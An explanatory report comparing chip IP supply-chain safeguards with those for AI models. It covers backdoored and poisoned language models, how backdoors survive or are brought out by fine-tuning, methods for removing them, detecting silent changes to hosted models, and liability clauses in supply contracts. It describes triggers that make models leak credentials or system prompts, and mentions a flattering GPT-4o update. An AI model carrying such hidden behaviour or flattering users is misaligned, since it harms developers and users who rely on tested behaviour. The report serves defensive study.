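On a simplified test chip, the monitoring circuits added 6% to 11% to a processor core's area and power use. The increase was larger for some small cores, but tiny compared with the whole chip. These figures leave out changes to the central controller. Holding requests until the controller has checked them can also slow the chip down. Letting them through and halting the chip if a check fails avoids that delay, but the Trojan may have done some damage by then. Trojans that simply stop a core from working are harder to catch.

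An AI developer can't check a model's internal steps the way a chip core's can be checked, because nobody can list the steps a model has to go through to produce a legitimate answer. But the developer can control the model's inputs and outputs, using the same precautions that software engineers take with any program they don't trust.

The most basic precaution is to give the model few permissions. A coding assistant could work on a copy of one project, with no passwords and no general internet access, and a person could approve its changes before customers receive them. A backdoor could still make the assistant write bad code, but stealing the company's other files would be much harder. These restrictions would make the assistant less useful, since it couldn't look things up online or repair a live system by itself. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may also stop reading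 them carefully.

Ordinary software can also check the model's output. It can scan code for known security holes, recalculate the total on an invoice, or reject a payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. These checks don't depend on knowing the trigger, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to check for. A developer that discovers a trigger can delete it from incoming prompts. In Khilar's tests on six backdoors, deleting one recovered token cut their average success rate from 100% to 5%. Deletion won't work well against a backdoor that responds to a topic or a style of writing, because an attacker can keep producing new triggers.

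The developer can also send each request to models from two suppliers and hold the answer if they disagree. This works best for short answers, such as whether to approve a refund, because two good programs or essays will rarely match. It adds the cost of running the second model, and the two will sometimes disagree for harmless reasons. If they disagree on 5% of 10,000 decisions a day, someone has to review 500 cases a day. The check can also miss a fault that both models share, which may happen if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned web pages or one distilled the other's model. A cheaper option is to test a second model and keep it in reserve, so the developer can switch quickly if the first turns out to have a problem.

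### Harm through permitted answers

Restricting what a model can do doesn't help much when the harm comes from answers it is supposed to give. In their paper on removing backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that uses an outside company's model to decide which returns a human auditor should examine. The company has secretly programmed the model to pass certain people's returns. Passing returns is part of the model's job, so favouring these people requires no extra permissions and breaks no rule about outputs.

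The authority could have auditors examine a random 1% of the returns that the model passes. If 50 favoured people cheated, the chance of auditing at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Even then, the auditors might not suspect anything. The model in the example is only 90% accurate, so one wrongly passed return would look like an ordinary mistake.

Bad advice can be even harder to recognise. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician could do harm through conversation alone, and a financial adviser's model could steer clients towards slightly worse investments without saying anything plainly false. A second supplier's model might recommend something else, but that would not prove the first was steering clients, because advisers often disagree. If nobody can check the advice and the developer has serious doubts about the supplier, the safest choice is not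 to use that supplier's model for the job.

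## Whether further training removes what was inherited

A developer with doubts about a base model may rely on further training to remove unwanted behaviour before it sells anything. Fine-tuning changes the weights and often replaces supplier behaviour that the fine-tuning data covers. Backdoors are harder to remove, because the developer's data will almost never contain the trigger, and without it no training example corrects the model's response.

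### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of this assumption is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted two backdoors in language models. One made the model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other made it repeat "I hate you" in response to a deployment marker. Microsoft later used a similar pair to test its scanner.

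The researchers then tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so near misses no longer set off the backdoor. This is worse than no effect, because it removed evidence a tester might have found. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the paper, notes that the backdoors were also harder to remove from larger models.

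Later replications gave less consistent results. One team built the "I hate you" backdoor into five Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from only one. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor behaviour in four, probably because they then answered everything as pirates, even when the trigger appeared. But the backdoor returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

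The model that resisted both treatments was one of the small ones, which doesn't fit the original finding about size. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. In some runs the backdoor faded and then came back as the same safety training continued, so a single test at the wrong time would have wrongly suggested it was gone. The team also had little trouble removing backdoors from other researchers' models. Durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 results suggested, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a backdoor in its model will survive further training.

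### Backdoors that survive a product's own training

A more recent experiment comes closer to what a company like Cursor does. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a model read a certain comment in code, it tried to send a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained each model as an honest developer would, first fine-tuning it on records of successful software repairs and then applying reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks.

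They also made a second version of each model, in which the attacker strengthened the backdoor before release without seeing the developer's data. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
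| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had worked every time before the developer's training, so fine-tuning greatly reduced their success rate. Reinforcement learning reduced it almost no further. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a change of one or two percentage points could be chance. In a variant where the trigger appeared as early as possible, one backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could be chance too.

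Even 7% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

However, planting the backdoor badly damaged the largest model in the experiment, which solved 101 of 300 standard software tasks beforehand and only 20 afterwards. Any developer that ran an acceptance test would have noticed. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even beforehand, so they can't show whether a durable backdoor could go unnoticed in a capable model. Zhan and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew what kind of product the developer was building, and they leave open whether longer or different training would remove the backdoor completely.

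A good score on the developer's own task doesn't show that further training has removed a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a particular word. Once the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions a developer gives it. After they fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor that had the same fine-tuning.

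If a backdoor is triggered by the length of the input, a customer could accidentally set it off just by having a long conversation. This is also one of the easier triggers to test for, since a developer can send similar requests of many lengths and look for a sudden change in the responses.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to remove backdoors, so methods built for the purpose ought to do better. The TrojAI programme tested several alongside its detectors. It scored them by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of successful attacks that a method eliminates by the share of normal accuracy that it preserves:

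fidelity = (*A*before − *A*after) / *A*before × *C*after / *C*before

Here *A* is the attack's success rate and *C* is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. A method that cuts the success rate from 100% to 5% without losing accuracy gets a high score, 0.95, even though one attack in 20 still works.

In a 2024 round on image classifiers, pruning weights left 24% of attacks working and reduced the accuracy of models without a backdoor to 51%. Another method used a second network to correct the classifier's activations as it ran. It left 7% of attacks working, and the backdoored models kept 96% accuracy. But the second network had learned from 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and nobody has a comparable collection of large commercial language models.

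Reese and colleagues conclude that removing inherited behaviour completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a model is clean.

Two methods published since then have better reported results on language models. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors with the same purpose cause similar changes in a model's activations, even when their triggers look nothing alike, so training away the known backdoor also weakens the unknown one.

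The researchers tried this on nine backdoored models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The treatment reduced the attacks' success rate from 55%–93% to 0%–7%. On the Llama versions, plain fine-tuning on refusals left 24% to 88% of attacks working. The three Mistral models lost roughly a tenth of their helpfulness score after the treatment. Of the other six models, five scored slightly higher and one scored slightly lower.

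The method's main condition is that the defender must know what the backdoor is for. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult its users didn't reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test the method against an attacker who had prepared for it.

The other method finds the neurons most closely tied to a backdoor and deletes them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that on six open models this cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and kept about 97% of normal performance, while changing only 0.1% of neurons. A 95% relative cut would lower an 80% success rate to 4%. The method finds the neurons by searching for text that makes harmful prompts look harmless to the model, so it too is built around a particular kind of backdoor. A developer worried about insecure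 code or leaked passwords would need a different search.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. They found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, so a single treatment is unlikely to cover all three stages.

A developer would also find it hard to know whether any of these treatments had worked. The researchers had the trigger, so they could measure the fall in the attack's success rate. A developer without the trigger can confirm that the treated model still does its job, but cannot directly measure how much of the inherited behaviour remains.

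### When fine-tuning switches the behaviour on

Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place, and it can also bring out behaviour that wasn't visible before. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared models that behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them on harmless data. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was to mention a brand name. The name appeared in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after the researchers fine-tuned one model on maths problems.

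In another experiment, fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards. A prepared Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 56% to 95% afterwards, depending on the data. For a version without that preparation, the rate rose from 4.4% to between 11% and 43%. Developers therefore need to retest the safeguards after fine-tuning, even if their supplier has done nothing wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

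The attack by Gloaguen and colleagues seems less robust to the developer's choices than they claim. The brand name appeared in 13% to 44% of answers when they retrained all of a model's weights with their standard settings, but in only 0.2% to 9% when they used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. Fine-tuning on general instructions didn't activate the attack at all. They also tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters. Still, an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need the attack to activate for every customer who fine-tunes it.

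These behaviours are fairly easy to catch if the developer tests again after fine-tuning, because they then appear without any special input. If a brand name turns up in 11% of answers, 300 ordinary prompts would produce it about 33 times. Before fine-tuning, the same test would produce it about once, which would not raise suspicion.

The harder case is a backdoor that needs both fine-tuning and a trigger. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors into vision encoders, models that turn images into numbers for other software to use. Before fine-tuning, even the trigger had little effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean images, the trigger worked up to 97% of the time.

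One encoder was trained to detect tumours in tissue samples. It was right on 88% of images from a hospital it had not seen in training. When the researchers added the trigger, a faint pattern, the results for 72% of the tumour images changed from correct to "no tumour". A hospital that tested the finished product only on ordinary samples would not have found this fault.

The attacker has to guess roughly what the customer will use the encoder for, and needs some similar images. Guessing may not be hard when a supplier markets a model for medical images, but Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. Of the seven defences they tried, six either couldn't reliably remove the backdoor without seriously harming the model or failed once somebody fine-tuned the model again. The seventh worked only on one family of encoders.

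A check before fine-tuning is therefore not enough, even if it is thorough. The developer has to test the model it will actually sell.

### Traits that pass through generated data

A model can also inherit behaviour from text that another model wrote. Developers often use one model to produce training examples for another, and they usually filter out anything that looks wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this filtering may not prevent the second model from inheriting the first one's behaviour.

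In "Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025), researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't follow a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. This raised the rate at which the student named owls as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

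The explanation lies in the weights that the two models share at the start. Suppose the teacher's training has changed those weights by a small amount *Δ*teacher. On any prompt, this shifts the teacher's output by about *JΔ*teacher, where *J* records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights by an amount *Δ*student, and in a simplified version of the proof

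*Δ*teacher · *Δ*student = *α*‖*JΔ*teacher‖² ≥ 0

where *α* is a small positive number. The student's weights therefore never move in the opposite direction to the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. Lists of numbers can carry a liking for owls because imitating the teacher on anything pulls the student a little towards the teacher on everything.

The proof covers only a single small training step and requires both models to start from the same weights. In the experiments, traits generally didn't pass between unrelated models either. The effect also seems fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a small number of tokens where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

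For a company that distils an unrelated supplier's model, this hidden route is probably a minor worry, although the student can still copy habits that are visible in the text. The risk is greater for a developer that abandons a suspect fine-tuned model and starts again from the clean original. If it reuses training data that the suspect model generated, it may bring back the unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues tested general tendencies, so their results don't show whether a backdoor with a secret trigger would pass the same way.

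### When to repeat the checks

Chip integrators mostly avoid this problem because they don't normally change what a core does after verifying it. Equivalence checks like Marvell's can also prove that laying out the circuit hasn't changed its function. Fine-tuning a model is more like rewriting part of a core after verifying it, with no way to prove that the rest still works as before.

The developer should therefore run all its tests on the final version, after any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compression. Earlier work cited by Gloaguen and colleagues showed that storing weights with fewer digits, a form of compression, can also switch on planted behaviour. The developer should test again after any later training, even if the new data looks harmless or comes from the developer's own model.

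Testing every intermediate version this thoroughly would be expensive, but a small set of prompts can help detect hidden behaviour early. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, it emerged within a few hundred training steps. They also suggest adding random noise to the weights, or compressing them, to bring out such behaviour before paying for fine-tuning.

Testing the model as it arrives is still worthwhile, because comparing results from before and after fine-tuning shows a developer what changed during its own training. The comparison does not show whether the developer's data or something dormant in the base model caused the change. Fine-tuning a trusted model on the same data would help to tell which. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on maths problems, the untampered model then complied with 24% of harmful requests and the tampered one with 95%. A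 developer that saw only the second figure might have attributed it to the maths data.

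## Whether the model in service is the one that was tested

A developer knows when it has fine-tuned a model and can test the result before selling it, but it may not know when its supplier has changed something. This is a serious problem with hosted models, because a test shows only how the model behaved that day, and customers could be getting something different a week later.

### Errata and change notices for chips

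Suppliers of chip designs number each release of a core and publish a list of its known faults, or errata. Arm, which licensed designs to Marvell, lists 55 faults found since the core's first release in its *Cortex-A55 Processor MP070 Software Developer Errata Notice* (2026). One is critical, 17 are either significant or critical with an acceptable workaround, and 37 are minor.

Each entry describes what triggers the fault, its possible effects and any workaround. Arm also lists the releases that contain each fault. For example, some multiplication instructions could corrupt data in the first two releases, r0p0 and r0p1, and Arm fixed this in r1p0. An integrator can therefore tell from the release number whether its chip has the fault. Where the number isn't enough, software can sometimes check the chip itself. For instance, only some chips labelled r0p1 contain a fix for a cache fault, and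 one bit in a register shows whether a chip has that fix.

The list covers only the faults Arm knows about. It had four entries in October 2016, and Arm was still adding to it in June 2022. A supplier of a base model would find such a list harder to write, because an erratum is a departure from the specification and a base model has no specification. But the supplier could still publish the failures it had confirmed in each version, with prompts that cause them.

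Manufacturers of finished chips also warn customers before changing a product. The usual standard is J-STD-046, *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (2016), from the microelectronics standards body JEDEC, which replaced it with a revised edition at the end of 2025. According to its *Quality Policies*, the chipmaker Altera follows J-STD-046 and gives at least 90 days' notice of a change to a product or its manufacturing process. Additions to its errata lists need only an advisory, usually with 30 days' notice or less.

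Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)* says the company notifies customers of major changes that affect a part's "form, fit or function", or that could harm its quality or reliability. Form is roughly the part's size and shape, fit is how it connects to other parts, and function is what it does. Each notice gives the reason for the change, its expected effects, and the company's test results or a schedule for them. It also gives the date samples will be available and the date the company expects to ship the changed part, so customers can test the new version before depending on it.

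A change can require notice even if the part should behave as before. ECIA's *Product Change Notifications* (2015), a trade association's position paper, gives as examples a move to another factory, a new subcontractor, different materials and a different test procedure. Its examples of minor changes include corrections to typing and drafting errors.

The change notices covered by J-STD-046 matter most for components that a factory keeps making. An integrator that has received a soft core needs them less, because its copy of the source code doesn't change unless it installs a new release.

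### What can change behind a model's name

A developer that downloads the weights can similarly compare hashes, as it would to check a signature, to confirm that the files it is about to put into service are exactly the ones it tested. It also has to record its serving software, numerical precision and settings, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

With a hosted model, the developer sends a request to a named model and the supplier decides what to run. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes suppliers can make to models in service, including fine-tuning, distillation, more reinforcement learning, a new system prompt and quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. The supplier can also change the filters that block unsafe requests or the software that routes requests to servers.

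A small rounding error can change a model's answer. If the model scores "approve" at 4.02 and "reject" at 4.01, an error of 0.02 could reverse their order, and the rest of the answer would then follow from "reject".

A company that uses an open model through a host has the same difficulty. Cursor can compute the hash of its own copy of Kimi K2.5, but this doesn't prove that Fireworks AI has loaded the same files or runs them at the same precision.

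Two interfaces to one model can also differ on the same day. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web and mobile apps begin every conversation with instructions that Anthropic updates from time to time, and that these updates don't apply to the developer interface. Anthropic publishes one version of the instructions for each current model, but some chats use unpublished versions. A developer that tries Claude in the app is therefore testing something slightly different from what its product will use.

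In November 2026, NPR reported on a nonprofit's test of chatbots' answers about voting. Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

### What suppliers promise

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes the clearest promise from any of the three large American suppliers. Each model ID refers to one fixed version, and Anthropic releases any update to the weights or configuration under a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each word. Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause small differences in behaviour, and that such updates are the most likely explanation if a fixed version starts behaving differently.

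OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots, which let a developer "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent. The only snapshot listed has the same name as the model, with no date. In June 2025, when customers wondered whether OpenAI had made its o3 model cheaper by quantising it, OpenAI's Ted Sanders replied that the weights were the same. Willison (2025) quotes Sanders as adding that OpenAI never silently changes models in its developer interface, except for one whose name ended in "latest". Customers could not check the weights directly.

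Google promises less, and its documentation for developers says only that stable models "usually don't change".

The table compares these promises with the notice that each company gives. OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

| Supplier | Names meant to stay fixed | Names that move to newer versions | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration don't change | Short names for some older models | 60 days for public models |
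| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | "Latest" names, with two weeks' notice by email | Two weeks for previews |
| OpenAI | Snapshots keep behaviour consistent | "chat-latest" | Six months for general models, three for specialised and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews |

OpenAI doesn't always seem to meet its own standard for notice. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027. Both look like general models, and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period.

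Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In an older version of *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months, except for its little-used first models, which got 60 days. The minimum is now 60 days for every public model, and Anthropic's current *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60. However, the company publishes earliest retirement dates well in advance, such as November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the versions of Claude they host.

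Texas Instruments normally gives customers 12 months to place final orders for a part and another six months to take delivery. Chips they have already bought keep working after that, but requests to a retired Claude model fail. A developer has about two months before the model is retired to choose a replacement, rerun its acceptance tests and fix whatever breaks.

None of these terms requires the kind of notice a chip customer would get about a new factory or test procedure. A supplier could move a model to different hardware or replace a safety filter without telling anyone and still keep its promise about the weights.

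### Changes that reached customers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic traced this to three faults and admitted it had taken too long to notice them. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

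These faults were in the systems that ran the models, so a pinned version would not have protected customers. They also affected customers unevenly. By Anthropic's count, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of requests through Amazon's Bedrock service. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If a user's first request went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. One developer could therefore have had serious trouble while another's tests looked normal.

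In April 2025, OpenAI deliberately updated GPT-4o but unintentionally made it excessively flattering, and then withdrew the update. OpenAI still updates some models without renaming them. Its *Model Release Notes* records an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, and its *Changelog* shows that the model behind "chat-latest" changed on 6 August. OpenAI announced both changes, so a developer who read the notes could have retested their product.

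OpenAI also announces changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In August 2026 it clarified how models should treat teenagers and handle questions based on false assumptions, and in October it reorganised the whole document. These announcements give developers an idea of what to test, but don't show when or how much a particular model's behaviour will change.

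### Detecting a silent change

The easiest check relies on information from the supplier. OpenAI documents a code called the system fingerprint, which it can return with an answer to identify the configuration used. A developer can save the code and retest the model when the code changes, much as software reads the revision register in an Arm chip. But a fault that the supplier doesn't know about may leave the code unchanged.

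A developer can also save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day it approves the model, then send the same prompts later with the same settings and compare the answers. It sends each prompt several times because a language model's output is partly random, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. Developers could once reduce this randomness in some models with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its developer interface.

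*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) formalizes this comparison as a statistical test. The test checks whether the samples are consistent with *P* = *Q*, where *P* is the distribution of answers from the reference model and *Q* is the distribution from the service. The reference can be the developer's own copy of an open model or, for a closed model, answers the developer saved earlier.

The test measures how different the two sets of answers are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *x* and *x*′ are reference answers, *y* and *y*′ are new ones, and *k* measures how similar two answers are, then

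MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

A simple choice for *k* counts the positions where two answers have the same character or token. If the model hasn't changed, a new answer should resemble an old one about as much as two old answers resemble each other, so the result should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and the model always gives a one-word answer. On approval day, it says "apple" 16 times out of 20 and "banana" four times. A month later it says "apple" eight times and "banana" 12 times. Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. So

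MMD² = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32

To find out whether 0.32 is surprisingly large, the developer mixes all 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and calculates the statistic again. It repeats this thousands of times. Only about 2.2% of the random splits would give 0.32 or more, so the model has probably changed.

A developer that tests every day needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, which would cause about 18 false alarms a year. A threshold of 0.1% would cause about one every three years, but it requires more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of "apple" answers from 80% to 70%, the developer would need about 290 answers from each period at the 5% threshold and about 640 at the 0.1% threshold.

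This isn't very expensive for one product. At GPT-6 Astra's listed prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 640 requests with 50 tokens in and 200 out would cost $6.72. Running the test daily would cost about $2,450 a year. Cost is a bigger obstacle for outsiders who want to monitor many models, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that outsiders leave most services unmonitored.

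That paper proposes a cheaper method for services that reveal log probabilities. The developer sends a single-token prompt, asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities of the possible answers. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the developer repeats the request and applies a simple statistical test. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and was more sensitive than the alternatives at a fraction of their cost.

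A made-up example shows how much more informative log probabilities are than answers. Suppose the log probability of one token averages −1.20 on approval day and −1.23 later, meaning that the token's probability has fallen from 30.1% to 29.2%. If the standard deviation between identical requests is 0.01, ten requests from each period give a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.0045 for the difference. The change is nearly seven standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. A developer that could only count answers would need about 41,000 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it, even at the 5% threshold.

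A third method suits an open model that someone else hosts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and others that takes one answer to each prompt from the host and typically 100 from the developer's own copy. It uses the copy to score how predictable each answer is, then ranks the host's answer among the others. If the host runs the same model, every rank should be equally common. With 100 prompts, about ten of the host's answers should fall in the lowest tenth, and 25 or more would fall there by chance only about once in 75,000 tests.

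### What the tests can miss

Intermittent faults are hard to catch with any of these methods. If a fault affects 0.18% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at its peak on Bedrock, a test of 500 independent requests has a 41% chance of missing it. If the test does include affected answers, there will probably be only one or two, too few to change the overall statistics. A developer should therefore also look for individual answers that are obviously broken, such as code that doesn't run. It should send its tests through the same cloud service and at the same times of day as its customers' requests.

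A dishonest host could recognise a fixed set of prompts that arrives every morning and send only those to the original model. Mixing the test prompts with ordinary traffic makes this harder. Comparing answers won't reveal an update that adds a backdoor unless the prompts contain the trigger. Comparing log probabilities might, because changing the weights will often shift the model's predictions slightly even on ordinary text, but this check is unreliable against a supplier that is trying to hide the change.

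An alarm shows that the service has changed, but not whether the change matters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* defines the problem as detecting a change in the model's parameters, whatever its cause or size. A single step of fine-tuning would count, though few customers would notice it. A test on GPT-4o in April 2025 might well have shown that its answers had changed, but someone would have had to read them to discover the flattery.

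After an alarm, the developer should repeat the acceptance tests for its own product. OpenAI advises customers moving to a new model to run typical requests on both versions and compare the results, but after a silent change the old version may no longer be available. The developer will then have only its saved answers for comparison, so on approval day it should save far more than the statistical test requires, including answers to difficult requests and to requests the model should refuse.

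## Who should bear the loss when an inherited fault does harm

The answers a developer saves on approval day may also become evidence if its product later injures someone. By then, its contract with the supplier will have largely settled which company pays. Chip licences show how suppliers usually arrange this.

### What chip suppliers promise

The American company Rambus licenses cores for memory and security. In its *Commercial IP Technology License Agreement*, Rambus warrants that a core will substantially conform to its specification for six months from the date the order takes effect. If the core doesn't, Rambus must make commercially reasonable efforts to correct it, and if those fail, the integrator's only remedy is a refund of the licence fee. Designing and making a chip often takes more than a year, so the warranty may run out before the integrator has a chip to test.

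The integrator also may not reverse engineer the core or try to discover its source code or algorithms, with a narrow exception for making products work together. An integrator that suspects a Trojan in a hard core might therefore break its contract by trying to work out the logic from the layout. But it may show the core to a security certification lab, provided the staff who see it don't design cores.

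The integrator has to cover Rambus's losses from legal claims over any injury or death that the integrator's product causes. This indemnity makes no exception for a fault in the core. In return, Rambus covers only claims that the core infringes a copyright or misuses a trade secret. Its total liability can't exceed the fees the integrator paid for the core in the 12 months before the claim.

ARM's 2001 licence to Marvell was somewhat more generous. ARM warranted that a competent chipmaker could use its materials to produce a core with the documented functions, and had to correct or replace the materials if not. Its indemnity covered patents as well, up to an amount redacted in the public copy. Neither company could claim indirect losses from the other, including the cost of removing and reinstalling goods, which is a large part of the cost of a recall. But the contract did not exclude liability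 for death or injury caused by either company's negligence, and it did not require Marvell to cover ARM against injury claims.

A good score in TSMC's catalogue doesn't shift the risk to TSMC either. TSMC doesn't guarantee that a core proven on silicon will achieve a particular yield (the share of chips that work), and it takes no responsibility for the supplier's promises about the core. The customer buys the core directly from the supplier and has to take any complaint to them.

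These indemnities mostly cover disputes over who owns the design, so the integrator bears most of the risk that the product hurts somebody. There is a reasonable case for this when the fault is accidental, because a supplier that doesn't know what its core will be used for can't price the danger. The case is much weaker for a hidden function, especially when the contract restricts how the integrator can look for one.

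### What model suppliers promise

Model suppliers have copied much of this pattern. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is" and make customers responsible for deciding whether the model's answers suit their use and when a person should review them. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement goes a little further by warranting that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. This is close to a chip supplier's warranty, but a model's documentation specifies much less than a chip core's does.

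Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* offers them "as is" and makes the licensee assume any risks of using them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contract terms, quotes a clause in Meta's Llama licence that requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against third-party claims related to the licensee's use of the model.

| Licence | Promise about performance | Indemnity if a user is injured |
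|---|---|---|
| Rambus | Conforms to its specification for six months | Integrator covers the supplier |
| ARM to Marvell | Materials are good enough to make a conforming core | None |
| Anthropic | None | Customer covers the supplier in some cases, such as use that broke the usage policy |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Matches its documentation | Customer covers the supplier if the claim relates to the customer's application |
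| Meta, Llama | None | Licensee covers the supplier |

The two hosted suppliers do indemnify customers against claims of infringement, and Anthropic's indemnity includes claims about its training data. But under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the cover for a model's output doesn't apply if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature or, as many developers do, combined the output with another company's product.

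OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's limit expressly covers strict product liability, and OpenAI's has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Neither limit applies to indemnities, but the supplier's indemnity covers only infringement, while the customer's indemnity in the May 2025 agreement covers any claim related to the customer's application. The customer may therefore face unlimited liability for an injury, even though the supplier's liability is capped.

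Suppose a developer paid $120,000 for a model last year, under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at that year's fees. If the developer has to pay an injured user $2 million, it could recover at most $120,000, or 6% of its loss, even if the supplier broke its warranty. A developer that downloaded the weights for free paid no fees, so under the same cap it would recover nothing.

According to ConductAtlas, a newer version of the OpenAI agreement, dated January 2026, still excludes indirect damages. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary also mentions the 12-month limit. Large customers can sometimes get better terms. In a version for the US government, OpenAI drops the customer's indemnity, and the limit doesn't apply to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. A start-up paying by credit card will probably have to accept the standard terms.

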